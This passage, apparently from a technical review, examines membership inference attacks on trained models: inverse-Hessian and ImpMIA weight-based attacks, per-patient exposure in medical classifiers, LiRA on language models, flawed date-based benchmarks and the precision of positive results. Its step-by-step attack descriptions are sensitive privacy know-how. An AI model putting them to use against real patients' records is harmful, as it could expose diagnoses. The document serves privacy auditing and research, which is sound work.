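If the model is exactly at θ*_in, then v = −u/n and I₁ + I₂ = −|u|²/n. At θ*_out, v = 0 and the sum is +|u|²/n. Neither I₁ nor I₂ is much use alone, because the attacker has to compare the displacement with the size of the pull. In a test on shopping records at an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.09% of members using I₁ alone, 0.70% using I₂ alone, and 16.7% using both. Adding the loss raised this to 19.0%.

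### What the inverse Hessian attack gains and costs

Suri and colleagues compared IHA with LiRA, which had 127 reference models for each target. IHA had none.

| Data and model | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IHA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 shopping records, two-layer network | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Clothing images, two-layer network | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
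| Handwritten digits, linear model | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The gain on shopping records is large, but the two attackers had different information. IHA needs every other training record to compute H and L₀, and it also needs the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. LiRA needs no training records except the target.

To separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra knowledge, Suri and colleagues tested two attacks that use only the loss but are given every training record except the one in question. On a smaller set of shopping records, these attacks reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for IHA. This supports their view that the weights themselves help, but it doesn't settle the matter, because they didn't test a stronger rival: LiRA with "in" and "out" models trained on the exact remaining records. The two attacks they tested used only "out" models,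 and both did worse than ordinary LiRA, which reached 0.767 with less knowledge but with "in" models too.

IHA weakens quickly when the attacker's knowledge is incomplete. When the attacker had all the other records, it found 19.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. It found 4.2% when L₀ was estimated from 90% of those records, and 1.6% when L₀ was estimated from 80%, which is below the 2.8% that LiRA found on the same data. With 20% of the records, it was no better than guessing. Suri and colleagues therefore present IHA as a tool for auditors, who may have the whole training set, and not as a better attack for outsiders.

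The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. The network for shopping records has about 22,500 parameters, and its Hessian has about 500 million entries. A network with a million parameters would have a Hessian with a trillion. Computing the Hessian for the shopping network took 43 minutes, after which each record took 0.16 seconds. By comparison, training LiRA's reference models took 192 minutes. An approximation avoids storing the Hessian and loses almost no accuracy, but it takes 85 seconds per record. That is practical for one record, but testing 10,000 would take nearly ten days.

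The method is also harder to apply to larger networks. The Hessian of a trained network is hard to invert, so the attacker must add a small constant to stabilise the inversion. On a four-layer network, the constant that had worked elsewhere gave a TPR of 0.16%, compared with 9.1% for LiRA. A larger constant raised the TPR to 12.1%, but nobody yet knows how to choose the right value before running the attack. The theory also assumes that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged, which is least plausible for an outlier.

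*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) independently tested attacks on models that were first trained on a large general dataset and then adapted to a smaller one, a common way to build medical classifiers. LiRA was the strongest attack in most of the experiments, but IHA was clearly ahead on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images, when the training set had many examples per class. In that experiment only the final layer was trained, which keeps the loss surface simple and probably suits IHA's theory. Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to IHA's access to all the other training records.

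### Rebuilding the weights from candidate records

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the weights and doesn't require the attacker to know which records were in the training set. The attacker needs the weights and a pool of labelled candidates that includes many members. For the hospital, the pool might be a regional archive from which it drew its scans.

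The idea is easiest to see with weight decay. Let the trainer minimise Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (c/2)|θ|². If training reaches a point where the gradient of this total is zero, then

θ = −(1/c) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The finished weights are a sum of gradients from the training records, and non-members contribute nothing. A similar relation can arise without weight decay. For certain networks that already classify every training record correctly, continued training in small steps pushes the weights towards a solution that keeps the records as far as possible from the boundaries between classes. At that solution,

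θ = Σ λᵢgᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The *margin* is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and gᵢ is the gradient of the margin for record i. In theory, λᵢ is positive only for the records closest to a boundary. ImpMIA therefore looks for the members that are hardest for the model to classify, and should miss many of the easy ones.

The attack proceeds as follows.

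1. The attacker discards the candidates that the model misclassifies, since members are usually classified correctly.
2. They compute the margin gradient of every remaining candidate and of its mirror image.
3. They search for coefficients λ that make the weighted sum of gradients point in the same direction as the weights, with a penalty for negative coefficients. They do this separately for blocks of about 150,000 parameters.
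4. They combine each candidate's coefficients across the blocks. A consistently large coefficient suggests a member.

This can work because the network usually has far more parameters than the pool has candidates, so there are many more equations than unknowns.

Golbari and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, trained on 25,000 images. In the hardest setting, the pool held all 25,000 members and 55,000 non-members, 50,000 of them from other image collections. The attacker didn't know what share of the pool were members. The attacker also didn't know the training settings, so LiRA's 256 reference models were trained with the wrong learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of passes through the data. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

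| What the attacker lacks | CIFAR-10, LiRA | CIFAR-10, ImpMIA | CIFAR-100, LiRA | CIFAR-100, ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.28% | 1.48% | 24.26% | 9.66% |
| The training settings | 2.56% | 1.48% | 13.86% | 9.66% |
| A pool from a single source | 1.94% | 2.14% | 12.66% | 11.60% |
| All of these, and the share of members | 0.55% | 2.76% | 7.90% | 14.86% |

ImpMIA clearly outperforms LiRA only in the last row. LiRA does better when the attacker's only problem is having the wrong training settings, and the two perform about equally when the pool mixes sources. ImpMIA's advantage in the last row seems to come from not needing reference models, since LiRA's have become poor copies of the target.

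In the last row, an attack can also score well partly by recognising images from the other collections. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a simple attack based on gradient size rose from 0.61 in the first row to 0.81 in the last, although the attacker knew less. Golbari and colleagues attribute this to the model's low confidence on the non-members in that setting. Comparing attacks within the last row is more informative than looking at the rise in ImpMIA's own figures.

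ImpMIA is of little use to someone with only a single patient's record, because it needs other members in the pool. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 6.8% of members when the pool included all of them, but 3.0% when it included only a tenth. The latter result was the same as LiRA's, and ImpMIA's AUC was lower. With a good pool, the attack takes 12 to 16 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 48 hours to train LiRA's reference models.

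It is only partly known how much the method depends on the type of training. Removing weight decay raised the TPR only slightly, from 2.76% to 2.93%, and ImpMIA also beat LiRA on two other image networks in the hardest setting. But the ResNet-18 targets had trained for 400 passes, long enough to fit their data closely. The relation between weights and gradients should be looser in a model whose training stopped early. It may also be looser after an existing model is briefly fine-tuned, because its weights still largely reflect the earlier data.

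### Gradient size and the shape of the weights

The simplest attack with weight access measures the length, or *norm*, of the loss gradient on the target record. Training pushes the norm towards zero on records that the model fits closely, so a small norm suggests that the record is a member. But the norm is also small on easy non-members, for much the same reason that their loss is low. In the first setting of the table above, the gradient-norm attack found 0.01% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.01%, the same as guessing would.

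More elaborate gradient attacks have uneven results. *LeakBoost* describes an attack that adjusts random noise until it produces nearly the same activations as the target image, then applies a gradient test to the result. On CIFAR-10, the attack found 20% of members at an FPR of 1% for AlexNet, an older image network, while other weight-access attacks found at most 1.3%. On ResNet-18 it found 0.95%, no better than guessing. The comparison left out LiRA, so it doesn't show an advantage over query access.

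Weights can also help someone estimate risk without attacking the model. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) computes a score from a network's last layer that combines how badly the model fits a record with how unusual the record's activations are. Using one trained model, the score identified the records most exposed to LiRA better than loss or gradient norm did. The calculation requires the training set, so it is more useful to the hospital than to the outsider.

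*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* uses no data, only the *spectrum* of each layer's weight matrix, which is a list of numbers for how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. One summary of the spectrum, the *stable rank*, is the sum of the squared stretches divided by the largest squared stretch, and is low when a few directions dominate. Across 44 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the stable rank had a rank correlation of 0.87 with LiRA's AUC, compared with about 0.67 for the generalization gap. On a table of numerical data, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.54.

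The spectrum is much less informative about confident identifications. Together with the generalization gap, it explained 82% of the variation in LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10, but only 19% of the variation in its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Stable rank may also largely reflect network size. A hospital could use such figures to decide which of several models to test first, but not to determine whether a particular patient was in the training data.

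### How much the weights add

The largest measured gain over LiRA is about eightfold for both IHA and ImpMIA. IHA achieved this on shopping records, but IHA requires a small network and an attacker who knows all the other training records. ImpMIA achieved it on CIFAR-10 with no false positives allowed, finding 1.41% of members compared with LiRA's 0.17%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, ImpMIA's gain was fivefold. The attacker in that test had a pool containing all the members but couldn't train faithful reference models. When the attacker can train them, LiRA finds two to four times as many members as ImpMIA.

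The outsider with one patient's record is in neither of the favourable positions. Having the file helps them mainly in practical ways: they get unlimited queries, exact probabilities, and an architecture to copy when training reference models. A better attack may still exist, since Suri and colleagues don't determine how much worse the best possible test on the loss is than the best possible test on the weights.

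## Which records and which models are most exposed?

The best attack on a model may find a few times as many members as the next best, but exposure can vary far more between records in the same training set. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which an attack found 4% of members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed record, the true positive rate was 99.9% at the same false positive rate.

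### Near-perfect success against some patients

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays, and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The smallest has 16,523 images, and the largest has 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. For each dataset they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 of the classifiers had trained on any given patient. Most of the networks were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the team took several precautions against overfitting.

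The usual evaluation attacks one model and pools the results for all records. Knolle and colleagues instead measured, for each record, how well an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart. They rescaled each model's confidence in the correct answer, as LiRA does, and fitted a normal curve to each group. The AUC for that record is then

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With the invented curves from the earlier example, the patient with the unusual scan has an AUC of 0.98 and the textbook patient 0.58. Identifying one record is enough to show that a patient was in the data, so each patient's score is the highest among their records.

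Measured across all records together, the attack on the small models did little better than guessing. Yet every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, and for some of them the attack was nearly perfect. The pooled results did not reveal these patients, even at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

The individual scores are probably somewhat too high, because taking a patient's highest score favours estimates that are high by chance. The mammogram patients had nearly twenty images each. With 100 models on each side, the standard error for a record that leaks nothing is about 0.04, so chance could raise the highest of twenty scores to about 0.58, which is far too little to explain scores near 1.

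Jälkö and colleagues identify a more serious bias. Training sets drawn from one fixed pool overlap, so the resulting models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would, and the fitted curves are too narrow. When each training set is half the pool, as in the medical experiments, the variance due to the choice of data is about half what it should be. If all the variance came from that choice, a measured AUC of 0.95 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.88, and 0.99 to 0.95. The actual correction is smaller because some of the variance comes from randomness in training.

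These scores assume an attacker with query access, the complete record and its diagnosis, and enough reference models to estimate both curves. Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers with incomplete records. They blanked out all but 20 of the 64 features in the emergency records, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the twelve leads. Attack success generally fell, but some patients still had high scores.

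In a more realistic test that required no model training, Knolle and colleagues used RMIA to attack two publicly available chest X-ray models. Their only reference model was an existing one trained on a third collection of X-rays. The pooled AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, each model's members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. A model may be more confident on any image from its own hospital, so the attack may partly have detected the hospital rather than membership. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also face such differences. Still, the result is weaker evidence that the attack would work for an outsider who already knows someone was a patient at the hospital and wants to know whether the training data included them.

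### Patients unlike the rest

To find out who was most exposed, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs and compared them with the whole dataset. The table shows how over-represented some groups were.

| Dataset | Group | Share of the most exposed 1%, relative to share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
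| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
| Emergency records | Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes | 2.3 times |
| Emergency records | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times |

The mammogram models were trained only to estimate breast density, without tumour labels, yet images with suspicious findings were heavily over-represented among the most exposed records. The most over-represented groups mostly made up less than 20% of their dataset. But group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, so small group size is at most part of the explanation.

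Unusual records are easier to detect because few similar records share their influence on the model. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk by averaging the outcomes of similar patients in its training data. If there are n of them, adding the target patient changes the estimate for that patient by

change = h · (true outcome − estimate without the patient), where h = 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the estimate without the patient is wrong by 0.6. With 199 similar patients in the data, adding this one moves the estimate by 0.003, which the ordinary randomness of training could easily hide. With only three similar patients, the estimate moves by 0.15.

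Linear regression follows the same formula, although neural networks don't average over neat groups. In regression, h is called the *leverage*, and it is larger for records whose features are unlike the others'. The formula explains why Dorseuil and colleagues combine a record's unusualness with the model's error on it, since a rare record has little effect on the model if the model would have predicted it correctly without training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports a similar pattern in photographs, where the most exposed images, such as one of a cat partly hidden by a red net, lay mainly at the edges of their classes.

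Some of this exposure may be necessary for accuracy. Knolle and colleagues point to theoretical work by Feldman on populations that contain many rare types. If the hospital has one training patient with a rare presentation, that record may be the model's only source of information about the next such patient. A model that doesn't learn from that record will leak less, but it may misdiagnose the next patient.

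### Model size and training method

Exposure rose when Knolle and colleagues trained larger models on the skin photographs. With their smallest network, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more. With a larger network of the same type, about one in 10,000 did. With a vision transformer, a much larger type of network, the share was one in 1,000 on small images and one in ten on images twice as wide. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because the last increase came from the same transformer design. The team also tuned the training settings only for the smallest network.

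The larger models diagnosed skin conditions much better. On chest X-rays, larger models also exposed more patients, though fewer than on skin photographs. The transformers were less accurate than the smaller networks on X-rays, so a hospital that chose one for that task would have exposed more patients without any gain in accuracy.

Good training practice can greatly reduce average exposure. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained image classifiers on 30,000 small photographs. A classifier trained without altered copies of the photographs was right on 100% of its training images and 77% of new ones, and LiRA found 19.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding cropped, mirrored, partly erased and otherwise altered copies raised accuracy on new images to 89% and reduced the share of members LiRA found to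 0.18%. Stopping training early cut the TPR from 18.3% to 0.16%, but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise reports that LiRA loses much of its advantage against models that were trained to avoid overfitting or adapted from an existing model, and that these models are no less accurate. But these results are averages, and Knolle and colleagues still found highly exposed patients even though they also used altered copies for their image models. The transformer that exposed one in ten patients had first been trained on more than 14 million ordinary images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* adds that LiRA's ranking of records is informative but unstable at the very top, so a single run does not reliably identify exactly who is most exposed.

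### Strong attacks on language models

Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Large training runs commonly use each text only once. Until 2025, nobody had tested a strong reference-model attack on language models at scale, because training even one reference model takes a lot of compute.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test the LiRA membership inference attack. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest training sets contained about 50 million web texts. Each attack used 128 reference models. In the main experiment, they trained each model once on every text in its training set and scaled the amount of text with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

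| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7 and showed no steady trend with size. Hayes and colleagues had increased the training data along with model size, so they expected similar results at all sizes, and they don't have a firm explanation for the variation. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models were consistently more exposed.

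Repetition had a clearer effect. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset, and 0.744 for a model of the same size trained twice on half the dataset, although both processed the same number of tokens. The second pass did not help the attacker at very low false positive rates, so it improved the attack's average performance but not its ability to identify members confidently. More passes over less data raised the AUC further. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after thirteen.

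When a model trains on each text only once, a smaller dataset doesn't always make it more exposed. The 140-million-parameter model was most exposed when trained on about a million texts, with an AUC of 0.753, compared with less than 0.7 for either 50,000 or 10 million. With only 50,000 texts, training presumably ended before the model had learned much from any of them.

The most exposed texts tended to be longer, contain rarer words and appear late in training. But results for individual texts varied a lot between training runs, so for many of them a guess of "member" could easily become "non-member" on another run.

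The texts that were easiest to identify as members were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even for the member most likely to be reproduced, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified and how easily it could be extracted, so an attacker who can identify a member can't always recover its text.

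### Attacks that detected the date

Earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 against language models, using attacks that needed no reference models. Many of these results came from flawed tests. Developers often keep their training data secret, so researchers used dates to guess what it contained. WikiMIA, a widely used test, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

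An attack on WikiMIA can score well by detecting when an article was written, even if the model reveals nothing about its training data. For example, anyone can recognise an article about the events of 2023 as new without consulting a model. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Das and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a classifier that used only the words in each article. It identified 94.7% of the supposed members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on the same test.

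Wang and colleagues' remedy is to use models whose developers published both the training data and its order. They take a checkpoint from partway through training and count the texts already used as members and the texts due later as non-members. Because the developers shuffled the data before training, both groups come from the same population. Classifiers given only the texts scored between 0.49 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513. None of the six trains reference models on the same kind of data, so this doesn't contradict Hayes and colleagues' result.

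Removing duplicates carelessly can create a similar flaw. If researchers discard non-members that overlap with the training data but keep all the members, the remaining non-members are more unusual. On one such test, a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

### Matching texts more closely

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on quality and date. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, and curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42.

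The average of 0.68 may still be too high, because Shi and colleagues did not match the texts on difficulty, and differences in difficulty can mislead an attack based on loss. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) controlled for difficulty in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how well the model already predicted them. They then repeated the final stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, inserting one document from each pair, chosen by a coin flip. The developer's own model, trained on otherwise identical data, was a nearly perfect reference.

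For documents that were new to the model and that the team inserted once, this reference gave an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. A reference that had seen the same data in a different order did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Using the public checkpoint from before the final stage as the reference gave an AUC of 0.603, and no attack without a reference exceeded 0.566.

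Repeated documents were much easier to identify:

| Copies inserted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 6% | 14% | 41% | 79% |

These figures come from research papers, with only about 100 pairs for each repeated level, so they are approximate.

Training on later documents also weakened the effect of earlier ones. Documents inserted during roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect. They still ended up about as detectable as later ones, because the learning rate was higher at the start and so their initial effect was larger. Hayes and colleagues found later texts more exposed, so the effect of timing probably depends on how the learning rate changes.

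The two experiments also seem to give conflicting results on document length. With a single threshold for all documents, most of the members that Banaei and colleagues identified were research papers, which are long. With a separate threshold for each source and an FPR of 1%, the attack found 52% of short posts from question-and-answer sites but only 5.5% of full research papers. The results differ because inserting many research papers made the model better at predicting research papers in general, including ones it had never seen. This general improvement was larger than the improvement on a particular paper from inserting that paper. An attacker without non-members from the same source could therefore mistake better predictions on a type of document for evidence of membership, much as the attack on the chest X-ray models may have partly detected the hospital.

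Jälkö and colleagues showed that even when the population is right, a single threshold gives some records a much higher FPR than others. In their tests, this made average exposure look too high. They correct it by first rescaling each record's scores so that its "out" curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Why patients and web texts give such different results

The near-perfect identification of some patients by Knolle and colleagues does not contradict the AUC below 0.7 that Hayes and colleagues found for language models, because the first result describes the most exposed individuals and the second describes all texts together. Knolle and colleagues' small classifiers also looked safe when results were pooled over all patients. Hayes and colleagues did examine single texts, but they measured how often the attack flagged each training text as a member, not how well it could separate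 models trained with that text from models trained without it. Their results therefore leave open whether a few rare texts are as exposed as the most exposed patients.

Exposure also depends on the amount of data relative to the model's size. In linear regression, the leverages of all the records add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of records. This doesn't hold for networks with more parameters than records, but it suggests why larger models expose more people when the data stays the same, and why the pattern can disappear when the data grows with the model. Individual records can still have far more leverage than average.

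Both data size and repetition make the hospital's classifier more exposed than a typical language model. It was trained about fifty times on each of 10,000 patients' records, whereas Hayes and colleagues' largest model was trained once on each of about 50 million texts. Careful training could still leave most patients hard to identify, but a patient with a rare presentation might be easy to identify. To find out, the hospital would have to measure each patient's exposure separately. This is practical for small models. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor.

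### What remains untested at the largest scale

None of these language-model experiments used a strong reference-model attack on a model much larger than 1 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their attacks don't train reference models on the same kind of data as the target model, so their results can't show whether the strongest attacks also level off at that size.

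Evidence about commercial models is weaker still. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They gave each model the beginning of a text, sampled many continuations and measured how closely these matched the original. The newer models appeared more resistant. But OpenAI had not published the training data, so the tests for these models separated presumed members from non-members by date, and differences between periods could be mistaken for signs of membership. One test reduced this problem by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, but the versions still came from different periods. The apparent improvement could reflect better privacy, different training data or a flaw in the tests.

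It is therefore still unknown whether average exposure stays low when both the model and its data are hundreds of times larger than in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. These studies also do not show how many individual records a frontier model exposes, or whether minority groups are over-represented among those records. The medical results cover only classifiers. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* (2026) reports that Knolle plans to study generative models for healthcare next.

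## How far can an attacker trust a positive result?

Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of members (its TPR) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members (its FPR), and it flags the outsider's patient. The outsider needs to know the chance that a flagged person is a member, which depends on both rates and on the share of members among the people the outsider might have tested.

### How many positives are right

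Let π be the share of members among the candidates. The attack correctly flags a fraction π · TPR of all candidates and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − π) · FPR, so

P(member | flagged) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The *precision* of an attack is the fraction of the people it flags who are members. With 10,000 members, the attack flags about 500 of them however many non-members are among the candidates. False positives increase with the number of non-members, so precision falls.

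| Share of candidates who are members | Candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |

The second row applies if the hospital trained on one in ten of its patients and the outsider knows that the patient was treated there. The last row applies if the outsider knows only that the patient lives in a region of ten million people. The same positive result is good evidence for the first outsider and very weak evidence for the second. Research papers usually assume the first row because the membership game uses a fair coin to choose between a member and a non-member. Niu and colleagues describe the fair coin as a standard convention.

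The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before it × (TPR / FPR)

With a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attack flags members at 50 times the rate of non-members, and differential privacy caps this ratio. If 10% of candidates are members and the TPR stays at 5%, a precision of 95% requires an FPR below 0.03%. If only 0.1% are members, the same precision allows the attack to wrongly flag only about one non-member in 380,000. A negative result is weak evidence, since it lowers a 10% chance of membership only to 9.6%.

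An outsider testing one patient can do better by using the exact score. For the patient with the unusual scan in the earlier example, the observed loss was 375 times as likely if the patient was a member as if they were not. That raises an initial 10% chance of membership to 98%, but an initial 0.1% chance to only 27%.

### When the attacker misjudges the error rate

These calculations assume that the attacker knows the FPR. To estimate it, the attacker needs the complete record with its label, comparable data from other patients and a fair guess at how the hospital trained its model. If the data or the guess is poor, non-members may score higher than the attacker expects, which would raise the true FPR above the intended one.

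Most published tests avoid this problem by setting the threshold with the target model's labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* set the threshold with reference models instead, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. The table gives LiRA's average precision on CIFAR-10. The "shared spread" version estimates one spread for all records.

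| How the target was trained | LiRA, 10% members | LiRA, 1% members | Shared spread, 10% members | Shared spread, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 90.9% | 66.5% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| With those measures, starting from an existing model | 70.8% | 49.1% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

Positive results were also rare. Both versions found only 0.08% of members in the last row. The precision figures are rough, because each model had only about 25,000 non-members to test, so a single false positive made the FPR 0.004%. Still, an attacker facing a carefully trained model should trust a positive result less than the intended FPR suggests.

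Other methods try to directly control the share of flagged records that were not in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this that can be added to existing attacks. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar goal for language models.

Limiting the share of non-members among the documents an attack flags can leave it with almost nothing to report. Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure with a 5% limit to the 4,832 documents they had inserted, once each, into a language model's training data. Even with their nearly perfect reference model, the basic attack flagged no documents. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score flagged 54 members and 3 non-members on average when half the candidates were members, and practically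 none when 5% or fewer were. Screening each source separately let the basic attack flag 617 members and 17 non-members from an evenly split pool, but 593 of those members were posts from question-and-answer sites.

### What someone with the record still has to learn

An outsider who already has a patient's scan and diagnosis learns from the attack only that the hospital used the record to train the model. From that, they can infer other facts, such as where the patient was treated or what condition all the training patients shared.

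Jebreel and colleagues argue that a positive result usually reveals too little to count as a serious threat. They consider an attacker who knows some facts about a person and wants to infer another. If the training data covers only part of the population, someone outside it may match the known facts, so the person can plausibly deny that the record is theirs. If the data covers everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is in it. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox. They add that the attacker also can't infer the unknown fact if two matching records have different values for it.

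They then reviewed 13 prominent attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Besides their limit on computing cost, they set three conditions:

- The target model's accuracy must be no more than 10 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to check, 10 passed.
- The model's accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result for the task. Of 50 combinations, 12 passed.
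- At least 95% of positive results must be correct when 10% of candidates are members. Of all 61 combinations, 16 passed.

No attack met every condition. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost to differential privacy is often unjustified, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

A test that decides membership by a fair coin flip makes positive results look more trustworthy than they would be in a large population. Some successful inferences are also harmless. If the hospital trained on everyone it admitted and the outsider got the record from the hospital's own billing files, the outsider learns almost nothing new by inferring membership.

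The paradox is much less convincing when membership itself reveals a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic trains a model on some of its HIV patients to predict how they will respond to a drug. The outsider has a patient's laboratory values and drug response, but doesn't know that the patient has HIV. Because everyone in the training data has HIV, membership reveals the infection even though the data don't include every HIV patient. A full set of laboratory values is unlikely to match anyone else's, so the patient could deny the inference only by arguing that the attack was wrong. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that membership in a sensitive group, such as an addiction programme, can itself violate privacy. Yet their first condition for a genuine threat is that the data cover a whole population, so the clinic's model would count as safe.

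Jebreel and colleagues also require 95% precision, but a less certain inference can still do harm. Suppose all members have HIV, as do 1% of non-members, and 10% of the candidates are members. A positive result from the attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% raises the chance that the patient has HIV from 11% to 85%. If only 0.1% of candidates are members, the chance rises from 1.1% to 5.7%. An employer or insurer might act on either figure without needing proof. Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results can provide leads for further investigation.

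The survey of attacks is weaker evidence than its count suggests. LiRA and RMIA both passed the precision test on most datasets and failed mainly because of the models their developers chose to attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* partly addresses this by testing better-trained models, but three of its four authors also wrote the survey, so it isn't independent support. The survey and this paper also judge attacks by their average performance, which can hide the few patients whom Knolle and colleagues found to be almost perfectly identifiable.

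The review also objects that attacks flag different records when researchers repeat the training. In the LiRA tests, the sets of flagged images from two runs overlapped by about half, and those from twelve runs by less than 8%. This weakens a list of the most exposed patients more than it weakens an individual positive result, because correctly flagging a member in one run is still correct if another run misses that member.

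### Starting from part of a record

*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for someone who has the model's weights but knows only some of a record's values. The attacker adjusts the missing values to lower the model's loss, then checks how far the completed record lies from typical real ones. They repeat this on a reference model. If the known values came from a training record, the record completed with the target model should look more realistic than the one completed with the reference model.

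In one test, the target model predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, and the attacker knew only a person's race, age and sex. The best version of the attack reached an AUC of 0.65. It tests only whether anyone with that combination of race, age and sex was in the data, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to learn that a particular woman has diabetes. Many people share the same combination, so the objection by Jebreel and colleagues is correct here. An attacker who knows more of the record can draw a stronger conclusion. When Knolle and colleagues removed two-thirds of the values from emergency records, some patients remained exposed.

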